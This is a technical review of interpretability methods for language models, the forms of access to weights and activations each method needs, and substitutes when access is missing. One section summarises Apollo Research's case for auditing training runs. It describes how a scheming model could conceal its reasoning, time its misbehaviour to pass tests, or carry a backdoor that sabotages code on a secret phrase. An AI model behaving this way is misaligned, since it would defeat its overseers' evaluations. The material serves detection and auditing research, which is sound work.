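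Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. An edge between distant layers can pass through a huge number of chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The disadvantage is that these edges pass through the real MLP blocks, which makes them nonlinear. This version needs bulk export of the residual stream at every layer, component-level access to attention, and either the heads' query and key matrices or a server that applies them.

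In 2026, researchers built attention into the replacement model. The research group OpenMOSS combined transcoders with a sparse replacement for attention, and Neuronpedia generates graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) used separate transcoders for GPT-2's queries and keys, its values, and its MLP blocks. Both models are small, so it is unclear how well either approach would work on a frontier model.

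Another option is to make the model's attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, this method requires training the model's own weights, and the graphs explain the retrained model rather than the original.

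### Open tools and new targets

Anyone can make attribution graphs for several open models without training a transcoder. The library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs from existing transcoders, displays them, and lets users test features by setting them to chosen values. It came out of a fellowship project that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced in May 2025. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method in a joint project published on Neuronpedia.

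*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the graph to explain a linear probe's score instead of a logit, which shows which features made a concept detectable. This needs the same access and changes only the vector from which the backward pass starts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text, using transcoders that each cover a single layer.

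### When one form of access is missing

| Missing | What the researcher loses | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | The ability to train a transcoder | An existing transcoder, or the model's own neurons |
| Gradients | Backward passes from each target | Forward passes from each source, with write access |
| Control over attention | Exact edges between tokens | Edges that stay within one token |
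| Write access | Tests in the original model | None that tests the same mechanism |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Shorter paths and better coverage | Per-layer transcoders |

In a frozen, linear model, a researcher can compute the graph's edges without gradients by adding each source feature's decoder vectors to the residual stream and measuring the change at every target. This gives the same edges as the gradient formula, with one forward pass per source instead of one backward pass per target. But the researcher can no longer start at the output and trace back through only the most influential features, as Ameisen and colleagues do to save computation on some graphs.

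It is a more serious problem if a researcher can't stop gradients from flowing through the attention patterns. Each edge then mixes the effect of the information a head copies with the effect on where the head attends. The edges into a feature no longer add up to its strength, and they have the same curvature errors as attribution patching. With read access and the transcoder's weights, a researcher can still calculate the part of each edge that passes directly through one token's residual stream. This leaves out all movement of information between tokens, including any path from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

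Without write access, a researcher can still make a graph if the interface offers suitable gradients, but the graph remains a hypothesis. Changing the prompt provides some evidence. For example, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should change the answer to "Sacramento", but a model that had memorised both answers would also pass this test.

Per-layer transcoders are easier to build than cross-layer ones, but their graphs usually leave more unexplained. For one patent law prompt, the replacement score was 0.37 with per-layer transcoders and 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, although completeness was nearly the same (0.78 and 0.80). For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1.

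The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another across layers. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction.

Better training of cross-layer transcoders has brought modest gains so far. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets a single limit of 360 active features per token across all layers, instead of a separate limit for each layer. This raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008.

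### Finished graphs from the model's owner

The owner of a closed model could run the first five steps on a user's prompt and target token, then return only the pruned graph, with its feature labels, strengths and edges. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which fit into about a megabyte. Anthropic has published interactive graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can study parts of a closed model this way, but only on prompts that Anthropic chose.

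For the sixth step, the server could accept a list of features to change, with the tokens, layers and strengths for the changes, and return the effects on other features and on the output. Users would depend on the owner's transcoder, so they would need the error nodes and both scores to judge how much each graph leaves out.

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To find circuits that operate across many prompts, researchers also need weights. The direct connection between two features, apart from normalisation, is

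V(s→t) = (Σ d(s, l)) · e(t)

with the same sum over layers as before. This takes only the transcoder's weights. Connections that pass through attention also require each head's value and output matrices, which are part of the model's weights.

Two features can have a large direct connection V even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying V by E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)], where E is an average over a large amount of text. This needs activation statistics as well as weights, and it can miss connections through which one feature keeps another inactive. They found most global connections hard to understand, but addition was an exception. Features that detect a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 feed into features for sums ending in 5.

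### Are the graphs worth the access?

Much of the work the method requires comes from the assumption that a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons with weak activations set to zero. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that a replacement built from each block's strongest neurons matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did. The two comparisons used different models and selected neurons differently, so they don't settle the question.

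Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, they could skip the bulk export and build graphs from neurons, which Ameisen and colleagues also consider a workable alternative. Researchers would still need the other forms of access and an interface that exposes neurons.

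Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Attribution graphs belong to that effort. As of December 2026, the team focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

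One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. Another is the need to investigate incidents where models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

These decisions weaken the case for asking a model's owner to build everything the method needs, though they are about where effort is most useful now and don't show that attribution graphs are wrong. An outside auditor would do better to ask for read access first for monitoring. A finished graph is worth requesting when the auditor has to explain one particular answer and can test the explanation in the original model.

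## Methods that need the weights or training checkpoints

Attribution graphs explain what a model computed on a particular text. Other methods study the parameters themselves or their history, for example to learn what an attention head would do with any possible input, or when during training an ability appeared. Such a method's need for weights or checkpoints is irreducible if no practical number of forward or backward queries yields the same information. Reconstructing the weights through queries doesn't remove this need, because unlimited read and write access around a linear component amounts to disclosing its weights.

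### Query-key and output-value circuits

An attention head has four weight matrices, which affect the model only in pairs. The query and key matrices combine into one matrix that determines where the head attends:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W(QK) x(j) / √d, with W(QK) = W(Q)ᵀ W(K)

The value and output matrices combine into W(OV) = W(O) W(V), which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token.

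With the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix and a head's W(OV) matrix, a researcher can test the head on the whole vocabulary without running the model, whereas a forward pass only shows what the head did with the tokens in one prompt. If e(t) is a token's embedding and u(t) is its column in the unembedding matrix, then u(t) · W(OV) e(t) estimates how much attending to token t raises the logit of t. High values for most tokens suggest that the head copies what it attends to.

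Multiplying one head's OV matrix by a later head's QK matrix shows whether the later head could respond to what the earlier one writes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) traces this idea to 2021. It also cites a study that used only the QK matrices in GPT-2's first layer to explain how the model joins pieces of words.

Most recent models rotate each query and key according to its position. This complicates the analysis because the head then has a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens. A strong connection between two heads may also never matter on real text, as with the global connections between transcoder features.

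### Singular value decomposition

In the small Llama model, each of these combined matrices has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is too many numbers to read. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as

W = Σ σ(k) u(k) v(k)ᵀ

The v(k) are perpendicular input directions, the u(k) are perpendicular output directions, and σ(k) is the strength of the connection from v(k) to u(k), with the strongest connections first. Keeping only the first K terms gives the rank-K matrix Ŵ that minimises the total squared error, ‖W − Ŵ‖². SVD needs no text or training, so it is practical even for large models.

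*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses SVD to find what attention heads read and write in CLIP, a model that connects images with text. In a language model, a direction that a head writes can be multiplied by the unembedding matrix to get a list of tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses this to study individual heads in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Beyond Components* (2025) found that single directions within one head had distinct functions, and that scaling or swapping some of them controlled whether the model predicted "he" or "she". That experiment needed forward passes as well as weights. The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also needs both, because it combines the SVD of a head's QK matrix with the outputs of earlier components.

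SVD has two weaknesses. It produces only perpendicular directions, and at most as many as the matrix's rank, which is 128 for a head in the small Llama model. Models probably have more mechanisms than that in the same space. SVD also ranks directions by their strength in the matrix, even if the model's activations rarely point along them.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to split all of a model's weights into parts that each do one job. Suppose several layers of a model together store the fact that the sky is blue. One part should contain this fact, and removing that part should not change the model's output on texts that don't use the fact.

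Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). If θ is the list of all the model's weights, APD looks for components P(c), each as long as θ, by minimising three quantities:

- Faithfulness: ‖θ − Σ P(c)‖², so that the components add up to the model.
- Minimality: the difference between the model's output and the output with only the k most important components. APD estimates importance with gradients.
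- Simplicity: a penalty on components that spread over many layers or have high rank.

APD recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models. It can't be used on much larger models, because each component takes up as much memory as the whole model. For a model with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers to store.

The second version, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, splits each matrix separately into subcomponents of the form u vᵀ, which take only two vectors each. A small trained network predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random factor

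m = g + (1 − g) r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The loss penalises changes in the model's output, high values of g, and any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The method still worked only on toy models in this paper, though later researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

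Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a full language model this way. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that damage the output most. Suppose subcomponent A raises a logit by 3 and B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes everything unimportant at once could wrongly label both as unimportant. The search would find that removing only A lowers the logit by 3. The full loss is

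β1 · worst-case error + β2 · random error + β3 · Σ |g|^p + β4 · frequency penalty + β5 · ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original weights. The frequency penalty discourages subcomponents that combine two unrelated jobs.

The researchers decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were active per token. Many spanned several attention heads. For example, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix captured attention to the previous token. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

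The decomposition only roughly reproduces the original model, whose loss on new text is 2.71. With random ablations the loss rises to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. Keeping only the subcomponents with g above zero raises it to 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. The worst-case search damages the output moderately after 20 steps and destroys it after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a thorough search can add up many small, harmless errors in the same direction. Their argument is plausible, but it leaves no clear standard for how much robustness is enough.

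The LessWrong announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models people care about. A reader objected that the method relies on each part mattering for few tokens, while circuits behind deception might be active very often after a model's final training. The reply was that the method can find parts that are active on nearly every token, such as those behind the previous-token habit, but would struggle to separate many such parts in one layer.

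### Larger models

Results on larger models so far don't support the claim that VPD is ready. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% and 22% of the time for VPD, compared with 20% for guessing, and 62% and 57% of the time for their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Their test used single matrices and VPD is a rival to their method, but Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also found that VPD with its original objective reproduced single matrices too poorly for their comparison.

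ASPD trains its subcomponents to reproduce a matrix's output rather than the model's final predictions, which gives a more direct training signal in deep models. The features that decide which subcomponents are active must also reconstruct the model's activations, as in an SAE. Applied to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, ASPD found components that match the steps of the Mary-and-John circuit. Removing one pair of query and key components from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed the head's usual attention.

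The disadvantage of ASPD is that its components don't have to add up to the original matrix. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so some of the doubts about transcoders also apply to ASPD. Training uses only activations, including the matrix's inputs and outputs, so ASPD needs direct access to the weights only to edit them.

Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices A and B that are mostly zeros. It matched transcoders and VPD variants in accuracy while using less than 1% as much data. One version uses no data and minimises ‖W − AB‖². That version could run on every checkpoint of a training run, although some of its limited accuracy may go to directions that the model rarely uses.

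| Method | What it minimises | Largest model reached |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | Squared error in the weights at a given rank | Practically any |
| APD | Errors in weights and output, plus complexity | Toy models |
| Stochastic decomposition | Errors in weights and output under random ablation, plus number of active parts | One layer of GPT-2 small |
| VPD | The same, with worst-case ablation and a frequency penalty | A whole model with 67 million parameters |
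| ASPD | Errors in a matrix's output and in the activations, with few active parts | All of GPT-2 small, one matrix of Qwen3-8B |
| SWD | Error in a matrix's output, with a limit on nonzero weights | All of GPT-2 small, one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B |

Testing a subcomponent requires less access than finding it. Removing the subcomponent u vᵀ from a weight matrix changes the matrix's output for input x by −(v · x) u, so a user with write access to that output can make the same change without editing the weights.

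### Influence functions and the local learning coefficient

Influence functions estimate which training documents affected a given answer. If M is the metric, such as the log-probability of that answer, and L(z) is the training loss on document z, the estimate is

influence(z) = −(∇M)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients are with respect to all the model's weights, and H contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. The result approximates how M would change if z counted slightly more in training. It describes a small change near the finished model, so it may differ from the effect of retraining the model without z.

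For the small Llama model, H would have about 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the most influential documents tended to share a theme with the answer for larger models, but often shared only its wording for smaller ones.

In practice, the user needs access to the weights because the weight gradients are too large to export. Each gradient is as large as the model, about 16 gigabytes here, so exporting one for each of a million documents would take 16 petabytes. The user also needs the training data.

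The local learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current one, then for small ε

V(ε) grows roughly as ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. With two weights and a loss of w1² + w2², both have to stay close to zero, and λ is 1. If the loss is only w1², the second weight can take any value, and λ falls to 1/2. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution in this sense.

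To estimate λ, researchers take many small random steps around the trained weights, measure the average rise in loss on n examples, and multiply it by n / log n. The estimate depends on the size of the steps and how closely they are kept to the starting point, so it is more useful for comparing checkpoints than as an absolute number. Researchers have mostly applied it to small models, where changes in λ during training can mark the start of a new stage. Ordinary forward and backward queries aren't enough for this estimate because the method has to run the model with altered weights.

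### What checkpoints add

A model's final weights don't show when it formed induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers computed induction scores for checkpoints of many small and large transformers and found that the heads appeared within a short period early in training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. One-layer models had no such sudden improvement. For large models, the evidence that induction heads caused the improvement was mostly that the two happened at the same time.

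Checkpoints can also reveal gradual progress behind a sudden change. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in 2023 with a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. They worked out that the finished model uses waves of a few particular frequencies to do the addition. They then went back through the checkpoints and computed two measures:

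- Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the model's output. It falls as the general solution develops.
- Excluded loss is the loss on training examples after removing those frequencies. It rises as the model relies less on memorised answers.

Both measures changed well before performance on new examples jumped. Using them requires first understanding the finished model, which is possible for modular addition but much harder for a frontier model.

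Studies like these need a series of checkpoints, and most companies publish only the last one. EleutherAI's Pythia suite is an exception, with 154 checkpoints for each model and public training data in a known order. The checkpoints for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, take up about 3.7 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Users could repeat the induction head study without downloading them if a server returned attention patterns from each checkpoint.

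### Training a model to be interpretable

A researcher who controls training can make a model easier to understand. Weight-sparse transformers keep most of their weights at zero throughout training, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Yan and colleagues cite 2025 work in which such models had much smaller, more readable circuits than ordinary models with a similar loss. But sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability.

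Finding circuits by training a new model requires control of training, and no form of access to a finished model is enough. The circuits explain only the new model, as with the GPT-2 retrained for sparser attention.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

It might seem that finding out what fine-tuning changed would require both sets of weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did it with activations alone, starting from the subtraction described earlier:

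1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Subtract their activations at a middle layer and average the difference separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. Decode each average with the logit lens and Patchscopes, and add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model writes.

For example, a model with false beliefs about baking began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista. GPT-5 then tried to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It identified the general purpose 91% of the time when it had these results and five prompts to each pair of models, compared with 39% without the results, even with 50 prompts.

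The first two steps need read access to both models, though a server could return just the averages, about 40 kilobytes per model at the small Llama model's width. Steering and decoding with Patchscopes also require write access, but none of the steps needs the weights.

The method works well partly because the training data was uniform. Minder and colleagues suspect the models overfitted to a theme all the examples shared. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the general purpose. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces. The method might therefore help an auditor check a customer's narrow fine-tune, but it probably wouldn't show what a company's main training did to a production model.

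### Computing on weights without holding them

Most of the methods above require someone to run computations on the weights, but the model's owner could do this. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggests that interpretability researchers could send code to a lab, which would run it on its private models and return the results. Privacy-preserving technologies such as secure enclaves are another way to provide what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

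| Method | What the server could return |
|---|---|
| QK and OV analysis, SVD | The top tokens for each head's strongest directions |
| Parameter decomposition | The texts that activate each subcomponent and the effects of removing it |
| Influence functions | One score per training document |
| Local learning coefficient | One number per checkpoint |
| Checkpoint studies | A metric or attention score for each checkpoint |
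| Weight-sparse training | Nothing from the existing model |

An owner who runs researchers' code on the weights has to limit what the code returns, because anyone who has all of a matrix's singular vectors and values can reconstruct the matrix. A list of ten tokens per direction reveals much less. Researchers who send code have to know what to ask for, and they have to wait for the owner to approve and run each new idea. If they held the weights, they could notice an odd pattern and follow it immediately.

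### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that outside evaluators should examine how a company trained a model as well as the finished model. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model can pass the final tests if it is careful about when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Evaluators might catch it earlier in training, before it has learned to be careful.

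A longer version of the post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, explains why the evidence might disappear. A model that is only starting to game its training probably has to write out its reasoning. Later, penalties for long answers encourage it to leave that reasoning out, and training for a friendly tone makes the remaining text sound more innocent. Developers who notice alarming reasoning may also train the model on nicer examples, which could hide the problem without solving it. The author estimates a more than roughly 50% chance that scheming is detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards.

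That figure is a personal judgement, and the evidence for it is thin. One piece of evidence is that GPT-5.6 mentioned being under evaluation less often than GPT-5.5 did in Apollo's tests of covert behaviour. The author suggests that the newer model recognises tests so easily that it no longer needs to put this into words, but it might simply suspect tests less often. Read access to both models could help determine which explanation is right. The author accepts that the concern would disappear if interpretability could reliably detect scheming in a finished model.

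The case is stronger for hidden behaviour that a developer deliberately adds. If a model sabotages a rival's code only after it sees a secret phrase, testers would have to guess the phrase, but it probably appears in the training data.

Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment, none of which requires evaluators to hold the weights:

- In checkpoint evaluations, evaluators test intermediate versions of the model, or the company runs their tests for them.
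- In data inspections, evaluators examine training examples, reward models and transcripts from reinforcement learning.
- In process reviews, the company documents what went wrong during training and what it changed in response.

The post acknowledges two major obstacles. The first is that training data and methods are among a company's most valuable secrets, and even one sentence about an algorithm can leak an advance. The second is that nobody has yet seen scheming arise in ordinary training, so evaluators can't check whether their methods would detect it. Companies have little reason to grant access before the methods exist, but outsiders can't develop the methods without access. There is also no agreement on how much corrective training is too much.

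Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. It expects little delay to releases, since evaluators can work while training continues. Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its proposal to begin with checkpoint evaluations run by the developer would require little. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Running the same tests on a dozen checkpoints from one training run would be a modest extension and would show whether worrying behaviour appeared and then vanished.

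## Substitutes when a form of access is missing

Most users of closed models can't ask the owner to run an analysis, so they have to work with what the interface offers. They can sometimes use it to estimate what they would have measured with the missing form of access. Some substitutes give the same number but take more work, while others measure something different.

### Without gradients

A user who can write activations and see the metric M can estimate a gradient from forward passes alone. The method of finite differences changes one entry of the activation at a time:

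∂M/∂h(i) ≈ (M(h + ε e(i)) − M(h)) / ε

Here e(i) is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and ε is a small step. An activation of width 8,192 takes 8,193 forward passes, one for each changed position and one with no change. The step can't be too small, because servers round numbers. In bfloat16, a logit between 16 and 32 has to be a multiple of 0.125, so a step that should change it by 0.01 usually leaves it unchanged.

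Attribution patching doesn't need the whole gradient g, though, only its product with the difference d between the clean and altered activations. That product is a directional derivative, the rate at which M changes as h moves along d:

g · d ≈ (M(h + ε d) − M(h)) / ε

The unchanged run can be reused for every hook point, so this takes one extra pass per hook point. If ε is 1, the numerator is the exact effect of patching. A user who can take the small step can therefore take the full step with the same number of passes and measure the effect instead of estimating it.

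Attribution patching saves compute because one backward pass computes the gradients at all hook points. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), the compute needed to patch k components on n examples grows with n × k, but for attribution patching it grows only with n.

Training a steering vector does need a whole gradient at every step. A user can estimate it from K random directions r(k), whose entries are each +1 or −1:

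ĝ = (1/K) Σ s(k) r(k), where s(k) = (M(h + ε r(k)) − M(h)) / ε

This estimate is right on average but very noisy. Its typical error is √(8,191/K) times the length of g, so with 100 directions the error is nine times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 819,000 passes, a hundred times as many as changing the entries one by one. Searching fewer dimensions takes far fewer passes. If the steering vector has to be a combination of ten known directions, 11 passes are enough to estimate the gradient for all ten weights.

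### Without write access

Users who can't change activations can still change the text that produces them. *Would this change your answer?* automates this with a pipeline called CHIVE:

1. Sample 30 responses from the target model for each of tens of thousands of prompts.
2. Have a language model read the responses and flag an unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
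4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

This method estimates the change in a behaviour's rate. One investigation takes roughly 200 to 500 responses and costs about $1 to $2. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates can reach 13 percentage points, so the method can reliably detect only large effects.

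The prompt edit shows only that the parameter names mattered, whereas patching could have shown which layers turned them into a wrong answer. A user with read access can also see where the edit changes the model's activations, but not whether the output depends on those changes. Edits have side effects, since a new word changes every activation computed from it. They help little when the suspected cause, such as a model's unstated belief that it is being tested, isn't in the text.

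Users can also edit the model's written reasoning, if the interface allows this and lets the model continue from the edited version.

### Without any internals

Some methods need only generated text or logprobs.

| Method | What it estimates | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The effect of removing one segment of the prompt | n + 1 for n segments |
| Shapley values | A segment's average effect across all combinations of the others | 2ⁿ, or about n for each sampled order |
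| Resampling | The effect of one written reasoning step on the answer | Many full responses per step |
| Self-report | Nothing directly, since it returns the model's own claim | One |

#### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

For a response R, the leave-one-out score of segment i is

score(i) = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without segment i)

The method needs an interface that returns the log-probability of a response the user supplies. If the interface returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, the method still works for short answers such as "yes" and "no", as long as both are among the tokens returned.

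Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduced the compute needed to measure the effect of removing each part of a long prompt. They found that the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences, so a user can score whole paragraphs first and then score sentences only in the most important ones. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping the top two reduces the number of passes from 101 to 32, and 21 of those are on a much shorter prompt. Combining this shortcut with smaller stand-in models and reuse of stored keys and values made the method more than 300 times faster in some cases.

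Leave-one-out scores are misleading when a prompt repeats information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-probability of the answer rises by 4 whether the prompt contains one or both. Removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values avoid this problem because they average the change each segment makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the segments. Both sentences then score 2.

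Exact Shapley values for 20 segments take about a million queries, because the model has to run on every subset. Estimating them from 200 random orders of the segments takes about 3,800. SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, also relies on approximations. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) contrasts gradient methods with SHAP and a related method, LIME, which query the model repeatedly but don't need its internals.

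If an interface returns no logprobs, users can compare the generated texts instead. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) masked one prompt token at a time and measured how much the meaning of the output changed. On sentiment classification with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, this worked better than the paper's logprob-based version. However, for interfaces that return logprobs for only the top few tokens, the logprob-based version gave missing tokens a log-probability of zero, which means certainty, so masking a crucial word could appear to make the answer more likely.

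Leave-one-out and Shapley scores measure a segment's total effect on the answer through all routes in the network, so two models could have identical scores but compute the answer in different ways. Removing text can also leave a prompt unlike anything the model normally sees.

#### Resampling reasoning steps

To measure how much one sentence of a model's reasoning matters, a researcher can keep everything before it, have the model continue from that point many times, and compare the final answers. But the model often writes much the same sentence again, because the earlier text largely determines what comes next. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls this overdetermination and therefore counts only the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.

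*Thought Branches* (2025) defines the resulting measure as

importance = KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

Suppose the model answers A 90% of the time with the original sentence and 50% of the time with a different one, and otherwise answers B. The original sentence's importance is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Sampling 100 continuations for each of 50 sentences takes 5,000 generations. The interface must also let users supply the start of the reasoning.

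A removed idea can also reappear a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* counts how many times a researcher has to remove the idea before it stops reappearing, and measures its importance again when it is absent from the whole text. Both versions measure the effect of the written words, so they can't detect a step that the model takes without writing it down. Patching or a probe might find such a step.

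#### Asking the model about itself

Self-report takes one query, but someone then has to check the answer. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. On new cases, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript.

Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about themselves and on data about the other model, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The Qwen result therefore doesn't show introspection, since there was no sign that a model had information about itself that an outsider with the same data would lack. When models were trained to give free-form explanations, the explanations helped weak readers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they made confident claims that were often wrong.

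### Without the model itself

Researchers who want to use circuits or features to explain a closed model often study an open one as a surrogate. Explanations of the surrogate are useful only if the two models work alike. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, tests how similarly they work.

The comparison covered eleven models, all old by the standards of late 2026: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't get logprobs from them.

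The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark. For each question, the researchers computed a model's log-odds, the logprob of one answer minus the logprob of the other. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed, which gave 27,516 leave-one-out scores per model. They measured agreement between two models as the squared correlation of their values (r²), which is 1 if the values lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other.

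| What they compared | Median agreement between models | How well it predicts leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.718 | – |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.451 | – |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| Size of the change in the last activation | 0.843 | 0.108 (size of score only) |
| Direction of that change relative to the answer | 0.201 | 0.257 |

The first two rows cover all eleven models. The agreement figures in the other rows cover the five open models whose internals the researchers read. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. When the researchers removed single words instead, agreement on leave-one-out scores fell to 0.168, while agreement on log-odds stayed at 0.719. Repeated measurements of the same model agreed at 0.913 or better, so noise explains little of the gap.

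Agreement on predictions was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons across all benchmarks, but much of this agreement arises because both models tend to say "yes" when the answer is yes. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the median agreement was 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for leave-one-out scores. Among questions whose correct answer is no, it was 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models answered correctly, the leave-one-out scores agreed more than the log-odds. The abstract of an earlier version, for the machine learning conference ICML, stated that prediction agreement "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. The later results support the weaker conclusion that a surrogate that gives the same answers may still be a poor guide to the reasons for them.

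The attention result is a particular problem for work on surrogates. Open models attended to the same sentences, but attention in one model was almost no help in predicting which sentences affected another model's answer. A researcher who found matching attention patterns could easily take them as evidence of a shared mechanism.

Surrogates do better at finding a single decisive piece of evidence. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen 2.5 14B identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for picking a sentence by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time. Liu and colleagues similarly found that when small models discarded half of a prompt's segments, they kept 90% of those that mattered to a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

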